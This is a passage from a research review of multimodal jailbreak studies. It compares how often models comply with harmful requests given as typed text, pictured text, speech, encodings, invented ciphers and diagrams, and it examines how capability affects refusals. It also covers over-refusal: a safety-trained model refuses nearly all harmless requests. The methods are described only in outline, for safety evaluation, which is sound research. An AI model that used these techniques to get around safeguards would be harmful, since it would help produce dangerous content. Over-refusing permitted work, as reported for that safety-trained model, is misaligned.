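Only 0.37% of typed requests were misunderstood, so excluding them barely changes the success rate for typed requests, from 50.70% to 50.89%. Excluding misunderstood requests of both kinds shrinks the gap between typed and pictured requests from 10.1 points to 8.6.

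The judge sees only the model's reply, and marks a request as misunderstood if the reply only transcribes the picture, repeats the prompt or is meaningless. But a model that copies out a request has evidently read it, and may be treating the words as a document to transcribe, much as models did with planted commands. Excluding these replies makes the conditional rate too high, but by less than two points, because counting every marked request as understood would only lower the rate to 40.59%.

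Misreadings that the judge misses could matter more. A model may refuse after making out only one alarming word, and its reply will look like an informed refusal. Counting that request as understood makes the conditional rate too low. For pictured requests, once understood, to succeed as often as typed ones, the models would need to have misunderstood 1 − 40.59 / 50.89 = 20.2% of the pictures, about five times as many as the judge found.

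Human experts agreed with 96.3% of the judge's labels for misunderstanding, but this figure is high partly because misunderstandings are rare. Only 2.3% of all requests received the label, so a judge that never used it would match GPT-5 almost 98% of the time. The F1 score, averaged so that the rare label counts as much as the common one, was 0.85.

Pan and colleagues test understanding separately. They ask the model a harmless question about what it perceives in each input, and five language models vote on whether its description matches the original request. Human reviewers decide three-to-two votes. In a sample of 500 responses, the majority vote on comprehension agreed with human annotators 94.2% of the time.

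A separate question can expose a model that refuses without understanding, but a cautious model may decline to describe harmful material at all. If the voters then conclude that it didn't understand, the test discards requests that the model would probably have refused, which makes the model look less safe than it is. The test would also discard harmful answers from a model like LLaVA-1.5, which could act on words that it couldn't transcribe. The benchmark's main results give conditional rates without the share of inputs each model understood, so it is hard to tell how much these errors matter.

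### How often models comply

*MMJailBench* combines 272 harmful aims with six jailbreak wordings, five kinds of accompanying picture and two forms of request, typed or pictured, so each model receives 16,320 inputs. The judge scores each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and an attack counts as successful if the answer scores at least 4, which means it gives actionable help. The averages below cover both typed and pictured requests, including those the model misunderstood.

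| Model | Average attack success (%) | Difference between typed and pictured (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | 34.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6 | 50.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6 | 4.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 47.8 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 51.6 | 19.9 |
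| Step3-VL-10B | 53.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.0 | 9.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 72.2 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4 | 1.5 |

GPT-5 graded its own answers, which could bias the results in its favor. But its harm scores closely matched human experts' overall, and a small bias wouldn't explain the gap between 2% and 78%.

Compliance varied widely with the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 32.1% of requests in the wording that worked best against it, and with none in another. InternVL3-8B's rate ranged from 0.1% to 88.4%, while GPT-5's highest was 8.8%. Claude's 9% average therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of wordings, and a different mix could easily double or halve it. Claude's rate also varied by subject. It was 15.1% for both cyber abuse and economic harm but only 0.9% for sexual content.

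The last column of the table gives the size of each difference but not its direction. For the three models with the largest differences, the direction follows from the pooled results. Every model received the same number of typed and pictured requests, so the average difference across models is the pooled 10.11 points in favour of typed requests, or about 162 points in total. The sizes in the table add up to 212.5. Differences in the other direction must therefore total about 25 points:

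(212.5 − 161.8) / 2 ≈ 25

LLaVA-OneVision, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each differ by more than that, so all three must have complied more often with typed requests. Combining the differences with their overall averages gives approximate rates for each form:

| Attack success (%) | Typed | Pictured |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 67 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 | 13 |

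These three models account for about three-quarters of the pooled gap in success rates between typed and pictured requests. Across the other 13, typed requests succeeded only about 3 points more often on average.

The misunderstandings that the judge marked can't fully explain Gemini 3 Flash's or LLaVA-OneVision's low rates for pictures, and they could explain Kimi's only if almost all of them came from Kimi. *MMJailBench* gives the share of misunderstood requests only for all models together. If one model had produced every marked misunderstanding in pictured requests, it would have misunderstood 16 × 4.14% = 66% of its pictures. To close the gap, Gemini 3 Flash would need to have misunderstood 73%, LLaVA-OneVision 76% and Kimi 65%.

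That leaves misreadings that looked like refusals. I worry about these most for LLaVA-OneVision, because it complied with two-thirds of typed requests and nothing else in the results suggests it is careful. Its 16% may well reflect a good deal of accidental safety. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi are recent models from developers with strong vision systems, so stricter treatment of pictures is more plausible for them, but only a count of misreadings for each model could settle the question.

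Pan and colleagues exclude from each model's results the inputs that model misunderstood. Their benchmark presents each of 972 plain harmful requests in 24 combinations of media, making 23,328 inputs. The table gives results for six of their 11 models.

| Harmful / refused, among understood inputs (%) | One medium | Text with a picture, video or sound | Text and sound with a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
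| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 / 72.4 | 9.3 / 55.8 | 11.3 / 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 / 76.4 | 19.8 / 57.4 | 27.5 / 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 / 77.6 | 20.5 / 46.3 | 28.8 / 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 / 74.6 | 21.5 / 57.8 | 24.2 / 62.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 / 82.3 | 36.8 / 50.4 | 36.6 / 46.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6 / 63.5 | 47.3 / 25.8 | 60.2 / 27.9 |

Refusals weakened in all six models when a request combined text with another medium. The clearest case is MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model. Among requests it understood, it answered harmfully 15.6% of the time when they were typed, 49.8% when part of the request was spoken and 62.3% when part of it was in a picture of text. Since these rates cover only requests it understood, poor reading can't explain the increase. VITA-1.5, another open model, was the best of all 11 models at refusing requests in a single medium, yet it answered harmfully 53.2% of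 the time when the key words were in a picture of text.

Models that refuse harmful requests pictured as plain text can still comply with other kinds of picture. Chen and colleagues gave five models the same 313 harmful requests using several published attacks. GPT-4o complied with none of the plain FigStep pictures, but with 81% to 83% of pictures that disguised the request and had the model decode it. It had to recover the request to give a useful harmful answer, so it understood the requests it failed to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with no more than 2% of either kind, but with 32% when parts of the request were spread among unrelated images. GLM-4.1V-Thinking complied with 73% of the plain FigStep pictures, which is consistent with its model family's poor results in *MMJailBench*.

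### Refusing harm without refusing everything

A model that refused every picture would have a perfect conditional refusal rate, so a useful test also needs harmless requests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) introduced one such test, MM-SafetyBench++, in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. It pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that differs as little as possible. For example, a request for help evading taxes becomes one for help reducing them legally. The accompanying picture shows the subject, either without words or with the key phrase written into the scene, such as on a signboard.

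The table gives unweighted averages over the benchmark's six subjects, from illegal activity to sexual content.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, no words in picture (%) | Harmful requests refused, key phrase written in (%) | Harmless requests answered, key phrase written in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 94 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 78 | 94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63 | 82 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 | 51 | 99 |
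| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 | 8 | 100 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after safety training | 100 | 100 | 3 |

GPT-5 refused nearly all the harmful requests with written phrases and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so its refusals depend on what the request is for. It refused least often on sexual content, at 73%. The safety-trained LLaVA would look like the safest model in the table if judged by refusals alone, because it refused every harmful request, but it also refused almost all the harmless ones.

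Writing the key phrase into the picture made every model except the safety-trained LLaVA refuse more often. GPT-5's refusals rose from 75% to 100% on fraud and from 43% to 73% on sexual content. This fits Li, Zhang and colleagues' account, in their study of safety neurons, that written words trigger refusals learned from text. But the words also make clear what the scene is about, and a model that doesn't recognize an activity in a picture has no reason to refuse it. MM-SafetyBench++ doesn't check comprehension separately.

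Its quality scores provide a partial check on whether a model understood the request it refused. The judge, GPT-5-mini, gives harmful answers 0 out of 5, blind refusals 1, and refusals that identify and explain the danger more. With written phrases, GPT-5 averaged at least 4.9 on five of the six subjects, so it nearly always explained what was wrong and must have understood the request. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals were also mostly well explained. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 0.8 to 1.2 despite refusing most of the requests. It may have been trained to refuse briefly, but its refusals are weaker evidence that it understood.

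Training can make a model more likely to refuse content it already understands. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on several sets of safety examples and then remeasured its conditional success rates.

| Harmful answers among understood inputs (%) | Typed | Text with pictured text | Text with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 |
| After training on typed examples (HH-Harmless) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 |
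| After training on examples with images (VLGuard) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 |

The typed examples helped with pictures and speech, but much less than the image examples did, as mismatched generalization predicts. The image examples also helped with speech, so developers may not need to cover every medium equally.

However, the safety-trained LLaVA in the previous table was also trained on VLGuard. Pan and colleagues found that MiniCPM-o's general abilities barely changed, but their comparison doesn't include harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The trained model refused only 72% of the pictured-text requests it understood, so it hadn't become as indiscriminate as LLaVA, but some of its improvement could still come from refusing too much.

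### Why pictures raise success in some tests and lower it in others

MiniCPM-o complied much more often with requests in pictures, while the models in *MMJailBench* complied less often on average. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, from September 2026, agrees with the MiniCPM-o result. It took requests on 13 subjects from MM-SafetyBench, an older benchmark, and put each entire request in the picture. On three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B), attack success was an average of 11.6 points higher than with the typed version. It was also higher than with versions that put only a key phrase or a generated scene in the picture. Across all four comparisons, success rose by an average of 7.0 points, with increases in 126 of 156 cases.

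Some of that rise comes from subjects where an answer may do no harm. For legal, financial and health advice, political lobbying and government decisions, success rose by about 17 points over typed requests. For the other eight subjects, which are clearly harmful and include fraud, malware and physical harm, it rose by about 8 points, from 31% to 39%.

Misreading probably had little effect. Smaller models from the same three families transcribed neutral passages almost perfectly, and misreading would normally make pictured requests less successful, not more.

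The studies probably disagree mainly because their requests were worded differently, as with FigStep and the font-size study. Pan and colleagues used plain requests, and the studies that found pictures more dangerous mostly did too. *MMJailBench* uses jailbreak wordings that already succeed half the time when typed. Models often follow pictured instructions less readily than typed ones, so a picture can weaken such a jailbreak as well as the refusal. The result depends on which it weakens more.

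*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested encoded harmful requests, which can also get past refusals when typed. On five leading models, these attacks succeeded less often when the encoded text was turned into a picture, and also when it stayed typed but an unrelated picture was attached.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* found that some models are generally more cautious when a request includes an image, which may be another difference between the studies. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of plain typed requests and with none when they attached a harmless picture. In the study of coded requests, an unrelated picture also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 67 points. This caution makes pictured requests look less dangerous in studies that compare them with typed requests that have no picture, even though the model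 may not have recognized any harm in them.

*MMJailBench* largely avoids the problem, because its typed requests come with pictures too. Its separate tests of the accompanying picture suggest that pictures don't always make models more cautious, and can make a request seem legitimate. A blank picture slightly raised average attack success, from 34.8% without a picture to 37.0%. Pictures that gave the request context raised it further, up to 47.7% for a document that appeared to authorize the request.

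The choice of models also matters. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tested safety only on open models, and *MMJailBench* found almost no difference between typed and pictured requests for smaller models from two of the same families (0.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.6 for InternVL3-8B). The two benchmarks therefore disagree less about similar models than their averages suggest.

### What developers report about image input

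Some of the safety results that developers publish cover images. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on the benchmark aggregator Wizwand, lists scores for GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5. All four scored between 93.5 and 100 in every category. For attack planning, GPT-4o scored 95.6 and both versions of GPT-5 scored 100.

These high scores agree with the low attack success rates that outside researchers found for GPT-5 and, on plain text in pictures, for GPT-4o. But the scores are second-hand, and safety scores of this kind normally credit any answer that isn't harmful, so a model that misread the picture would pass. Google DeepMind found minimal policy violations for Gemma 4 with image input, but that result has the same limitation.

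A refusal may come from protections outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), for its first widely available model with image input, describes an early example. Besides training the model to refuse, OpenAI added external protections to stop people from using pictures with overlaid text to get around its text safeguards. *MMJailBench* tested commercial models through their official interfaces, so similar protections may have contributed to the results for GPT-5 and Claude. Whether they did makes little difference to a customer of the same service, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model learned or who runs it without the filters, as the Cisco team did.

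Broad safety claims about newer models are a poor substitute for measurements on text in images. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model handles difficult unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This claim covers requests in general, so GPT-6 Astra could have improved overall without improving on requests in images.

### Models by strength of evidence

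In the table below, refusal "holds" if a model gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests with clear pictures, is "partial" between 10% and 40%, and is "weak" above 40%. These thresholds are arbitrary, and different tests used different requests, so small differences between models mean little. The *MMJailBench* figures cover only pictured requests and are estimated from each model's average and the difference between its typed and pictured rates. Where that difference is sizeable but its direction is unknown, the table gives a range.

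| Model | Refusal of legible content | Evidence and date | Comprehension checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Holds | Under 4% success in *MMJailBench* (August 2026); 94% refused in the benchmark by Zhang, He and colleagues (March 2026) | Not for this model alone, but its refusals named the danger |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Holds, with exceptions for some jailbreaks | About 9% in *MMJailBench* (August 2026); 1% on FigStep but 32% on composite pictures in Chen and colleagues' tests (October 2026) | Not for this model alone |
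| GPT-4o | Holds for plain text only | 0% on FigStep but up to 83% on disguised requests in Chen and colleagues' tests (October 2026) | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Holds | 9.3% of understood inputs combining text with one other medium, in Pan and colleagues' tests (November 2026) | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Partial | 19.8% on the same measure, Pan and colleagues (November 2026) | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Partial | 20.5% on the same measure, Pan and colleagues (November 2026); about 13% in *MMJailBench* (August 2026) | Yes, by Pan and colleagues |
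| Qwen3-VL-8B | Partial | 13% to 27% in *MMJailBench* (August 2026); 13% on FigStep in Chen and colleagues' tests (October 2026) | Not for this model alone |
| Kimi K2.5 | Partial | About 19% in *MMJailBench* (August 2026) | Not for this model alone |
| Grok 4 Fast | Weak | 42% to 46% in *MMJailBench* (August 2026) | Not for this model alone |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Weak | 62.3% of understood requests with pictured text, Pan and colleagues (November 2026) | Yes |
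| Gemma 3 12B | Weak | 61% to 75% in *MMJailBench* (August 2026) | Not for this model alone |
| GLM-4.6V | Weak | About 78% in *MMJailBench* (August 2026) | Not for this model alone |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Unknown | About 16% pictured but 67% typed in *MMJailBench* (August 2026), so poor reading may explain the low rate | Not for this model alone |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | General safety claims from OpenAI (September 2026); not among the models in the benchmarks above | No |

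## Does greater capability weaken or strengthen safety?

A more capable model understands harmful requests that a weaker one would miss, so it loses some accidental safety. It may also recognize more of those requests as harmful and refuse them. In the formula from the first section, better understanding raises *r*, the share of requests the model reads, while better recognition of harm lowers *c*, the share of those it complies with. The attack success rate is *r* × *c*, so an upgrade makes attacks more successful whenever

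*r*(new) × *c*(new) > *r*(old) × *c*(old)

For attack success to stay level, compliance has to fall by a proportion of 1 − *r*(old) / *r*(new). If the new model reads 95% of requests, the fall required depends on how many the old one read:

| Requests the old model read | Fall in compliance that keeps attack success level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 5% |

Better reading can make attacks much more successful only while models still read the input badly. Current models read clear pictures of text almost perfectly, so the success of attacks using those pictures depends almost entirely on whether the model refuses. But a new model may go from understanding almost no hard encodings and complicated diagrams to understanding most of them, so attacks that use them could succeed much more often.

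### Encoded requests that only stronger models could decode

The clearest early evidence comes from typed text. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. The paper distinguished this from "competing objectives", where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe.

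To test the idea, they sent models 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing in a standard encoding that looks like gibberish to a person. They sorted the answers by hand, marking an answer "unclear" if it was off-topic or the model had not understood the request.

| Encoded requests (%) | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 6 | 91 |
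| GPT-4 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3 | 38 | 56 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a clear answer to only three of the 32 requests and complied with one. GPT-4 gave a clear answer to all 32 and complied with 11. Each model complied with about a third of the requests it understood, so the whole difference in compliance rates, 3% versus 34%, could come from GPT-4 understanding more of the requests. However, three requests are far too few to estimate a rate.

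The same upgrade that made the model more vulnerable to one kind of attack made it less vulnerable to role-play jailbreaks in plain English. Two of these jailbreaks each succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 75% and 50% with GPT-4. Both models could read the prompts, so the difference had to come from how often they refused, and GPT-4 had gone through much more safety training.

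Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling alone won't fix mismatched generalization and may make it worse. They suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow another encoding, which confused GPT-4 62% of the time. They also called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't flag a request it can't decode. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the diagnosis to recent training methods and predicts that attacks a model resists one at a time may work in combination.

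### Invented encodings and models that reason

A test with a familiar encoding gives an all-or-nothing result, because a model either learned it in training or didn't. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) instead taught models invented encodings of adjustable difficulty. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini mostly refused when the encodings were easy and mostly produced gibberish when they were hardest. Attacks succeeded most often at intermediate difficulty, much as they did with small print in the study by Song and colleagues.

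The table compares the invented encodings with 11 known ones on 320 harmful requests. The invented encodings counted as a success on a request if any of 20 to 40 tries worked, and the known encodings did if any of the 11 worked.

| Attack success (%) | Invented encodings | Any of 11 known encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1 | 39.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3 | 20.9 |
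| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 28.1 |

In Huang and colleagues' full results, greater capability gave no dependable protection against invented encodings. For the Claude models, success with known encodings fell by almost half from Haiku to 3.5 Sonnet, while success with invented ones stayed around 80%. Huang and colleagues also say that the attack gets stronger with scale. They base this on a smaller test, with 35 requests and six tries, in which the attack peaked highest on the most capable model in each of three families. In the full results, however, GPT-4o complied less often than GPT-4o-mini, despite slightly more tries, and Claude 3 Opus complied less often than the much smaller Haiku.

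They attribute their results to computational overload rather than mismatched generalization. In their view, a model that has to translate, answer and check for harm at once does all three worse as the translation gets harder. The models' scores on an ordinary exam also fell steadily with harder encodings. But as in the dispute over small print, the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. An invented encoding is both difficult and absent from safety training, so both explanations predict that it will get past refusals.

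Their test of filters, in which a second model checked the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bears on the parity argument. Another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked no harmless requests as the checker, but it lowered attack success by only 10 points from 73.8%. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of harmless requests. A checker that can decode as well as the model it protects can evidently still miss the harm, so parity in understanding may be necessary but isn't enough.

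By 2025, safety training seems to have caught up with the simple encodings, at least at some companies. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao et al., 2025) tested five of them on models that reason before answering. Their success rates were 0% to 1.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0% to 16% on o4-mini, and 44% to 56% on DeepSeek-R1. The encoding that had worked on over a third of requests with GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 was among the five, and it failed every time on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The requests were different, so the comparison is rough.

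Nguyen and colleagues also combined encodings to make requests harder to decode, and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the model recovered less of the original request as the encoding got harder, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell. Reasoning made the model safer against the simplest encodings but less safe against anything harder. With reasoning on, attack success peaked higher (above 65%) and at a more difficult level of encoding.

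This comparison is unusually clean because both modes share the same weights and refusal training. Reasoning helps the model both decode a request and notice that it is harmful. Noticing the harm mattered more with simple encodings, which the model could decode without reasoning, while the improved decoding mattered more with harder ones. The requests also included jailbreak wording, so the size of the effect may be specific to that wording.

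The benefit of reasoning is clearer in comparisons between models. *MetaCipher* (2025) found that all but one of the reasoning models it tested resisted encoded requests much better than the non-reasoning models. But when an attacker could try every encoding, at least one worked on 45% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust model, and on more than 93% of requests to each non-reasoning model. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that older and smaller models answered encoded requests with gibberish, while several newer ones could be attacked. It also reports that refusals held when the models reasoned first, though with only five samples per model.

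### Better models also give better answers

So far an answer has counted as either harmful or not. But a weak model that half-understands an encoded request may comply and still be of little use, which is also a kind of accidental safety. Researchers call the loss of ability under a jailbreak the jailbreak tax. It adds a third term:

expected harm = P(content is read) × P(model complies, given that it was read) × usefulness of the answer

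In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much performance models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which encode the request, to multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Stronger models lost less partly because they were better at decoding the requests. In transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers (0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not.

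The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent. So the jailbreak tax hasn't disappeared for the kind of work where a skilled assistant would be most dangerous. The study measured how well the models answered exam questions, not how often they refused harmful requests, and a model can keep all its abilities under a jailbreak and still refuse. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release, which seems right given how quickly it shrank from one model to the next.

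### Image generators that could not spell

A model can also be safe by accident because it can't produce the harmful content, even if it understands the request. In 2024 many image generators were safe in this way because they rendered written words badly. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, asked nine of them for pictures containing a sign. The scene and the words were each harmless alone but hateful, fraudulent or otherwise harmful together. When a model garbled the words, the picture was usually harmless.

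Across 1,400 requests, the share of harmful pictures ranged from 7.4% to 69.1%, depending on the model. It was 25.1% for OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and 68.2% for its successor, DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 also spelled text most accurately, although it got the whole text right only about 10% of the time and part of it about half the time. Safe Latent Diffusion had the lowest rate. It has built-in measures against inappropriate images, but Liu and colleagues attribute its low rate mainly to poor spelling.

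The OpenAI figures count only pictures that passed the company's filters, which blocked more pictures from DALL·E 3 than from DALL·E 2. If blocked pictures count as safe, the unsafe rates are about 23% for DALL·E 2 and 52% for DALL·E 3, so the filters offset only part of the difference. The evidence that spelling was responsible is a correlation across nine models, and a generator that spells better probably also follows the rest of the request better. GPT-4o judged the pictures and agreed with human labels only 74% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

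Image generators have since become much better at spelling. The one OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025 can fill a menu or a sign with mostly correct text. Little of the protection that poor spelling gave in 2024 is likely to remain, so safety now depends on refusals and on filters that consider the picture and its words together. The filters Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 could detect harm in the words or the picture alone, but not in the combination.

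### Harm that depends on understanding a diagram

When the harmful information is in a diagram, reading the words in the image is also not enough. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 440 such cases, each pairing a harmless-sounding typed question with a real technical image such as a schematic or a floor plan. A case qualified only if a model could achieve the harmful goal by interpreting the image, but not from the question alone or from the question plus a written description of the image up to 512 tokens long. A longer description might be enough in some cases, so the difference between these images and pictures of text is partly how long a description would need to be.

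A model that can't follow a diagram can't answer accurately about it, even if it is willing to comply. This limitation probably still provides some protection, because interpreting a diagram is harder than reading a sentence. The protection should shrink as models improve. The remedy that Song and colleagues proposed for small print would not replace it, because transcribing a diagram's labels would leave the model with a harmless-looking transcript to judge.

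The table shows how often eight models gave a harmful answer, first to a direct request and then in a conversation planned by an automated attacker.

| Attack success (%) | Direct request | Planned conversation |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 27.2 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 13.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 36.9 |
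| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.7 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6 | 13.8 |

The three small open models had the highest rates, but they should have had the lowest if understanding were the main limit. Weak refusals seem to have mattered more than weak vision. Alternatively, the judge may have accepted answers that sounded right but misread the diagram. The benchmark can't rule this out because it doesn't separately check whether a model understood each image. A harmless question about how the parts of the diagram relate would test that understanding.

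The two newer models moved in opposite directions. GPT-5 complied less than GPT-4o on both measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied more than Sonnet 3.7, and the increase in planned conversations, from 27.2% to 46.3%, is too large to be due to chance. This may be because Sonnet 4.5 understands diagrams better, refuses less often, or both.

### A scaling law for attackers and targets

If capability helps a model recognize harm, more capable models should resist attacks better when they can easily read the prompt. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested this with typed prompts in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). In each trial, one language model, with its own refusals removed, tried to talk another into complying with a harmful request. They ran more than 600 pairings of attackers with 29 target models, using four attack methods, 50 harmful requests and up to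 25 tries per request. For each pairing, they kept the result of the most successful method.

They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. To compare scores near 0% or 100% sensibly, they converted each one to a logit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

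Attack success then follows an S-shaped curve. With the median values across targets, the relation is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. For that attacker, the relation gives these rates:

| Target's exam score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for recent reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. Panfilov and colleagues also used the median relation to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. That forecast relies on large negative gaps, where the relation is least certain. At a gap of −3.5, the relation predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, but the paper reports only that measured success at such gaps did not exceed 20%.

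Greater capability also helps the attacker. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success depends on the gap between the attacker's score and the target's, and a deployed model's score stays the same while attackers improve, so a model that is safe from today's attackers may not be safe from next year's.

The curve also doesn't show that capability itself makes a model refuse, because newer models usually have both higher exam scores and more safety training. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Capability may make refusal training more effective, but the exceptions suggest that a developer's choices can matter more.

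The law also doesn't account for whether the target can read an attack, because the attacks were in ordinary language that all the targets could presumably understand. For pictures or encodings that weaker models can't read, the predicted success rate would have to be multiplied by the share of requests the target understands. If a weak model understood a fifth of them, attacks would succeed a fifth as often as the curve predicts, and the model would appear five times as safe. As models improved, attack success could then rise because they understood more of the requests, before falling because they complied with fewer of them.

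Song and colleagues' results for the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL contain a hint of this. In the smallest print, the larger model read slightly more of the text and complied more often than the smaller one. It complied less often at every larger letter size and with typed text. Two models are too few to show a trend, and their reading at the smallest size differed by only about four points, so better reading may not explain the whole reversal.

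### Successive generations on the same test

Developers change many things at once in a new model, so the effect on safety varies. Each row below compares two models on the same test.

| Older → newer model | Test | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Qwen3-VL-8B | *MMJailBench* | 59.5 → 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Qwen3-VL-Plus | *MMJailBench* | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B → GLM-4.6V | *MMJailBench* | 72.2 → 78.4 |
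| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | Understood requests combining text with one other medium, Pan and colleagues | 9.3 → 19.8 |
| Gemma 3n E4B → Gemma 4 E4B | Spoken requests, *SpeechJBB* | 8.2 → 29.2 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Direct requests about diagrams, Zhang and colleagues | 5.0 → 0.6 |

The Qwen rows could support opposite conclusions about progress, depending on the model. Attack success fell by two-thirds in the new generation for Qwen3-VL-8B but barely changed for Qwen3-VL-Plus, the hosted model. Both averages combine typed requests with requests in pictures, so neither measures how safely a model handles images.

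The published differences between typed and pictured requests imply that typed attacks succeeded at least 59% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 27% of the time against Qwen3-VL-8B. A model doesn't need its image encoder to read typed text, so a change in vision can't account for that fall of at least 32 points. Stronger refusals are the most likely explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B also refused more consistently, with an attack success rate that varied by 15.6 points across the benchmark's six jailbreak wordings, compared with 90.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

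The near-equal averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus hide large changes in both directions.

| Attack success by subject (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 60.9 | 28.7 | 80.2 |
| Cyber abuse | 67.3 | 37.6 | 80.8 |
| Economic harm | 70.8 | 30.3 | 84.0 |
| Violence | 66.9 | 11.2 | 43.4 |
| Sexual content | 50.8 | 4.7 | 24.9 |

Better reading alone would probably raise success in every subject, since a request about fraud is no harder to read than one about violence. The mixed pattern suggests that Qwen3-VL-Plus had learned to refuse some subjects more firmly than others. Its greater ability may also have made some vague answers about hacking or fraud usable, and the benchmark's judge would score those as more harmful.

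The Gemini and Gemma rows are easier to interpret because differences in perception explain little of the newer models' higher compliance. The Gemini test left out misunderstood requests, and the two Gemma models transcribed speech about equally well.

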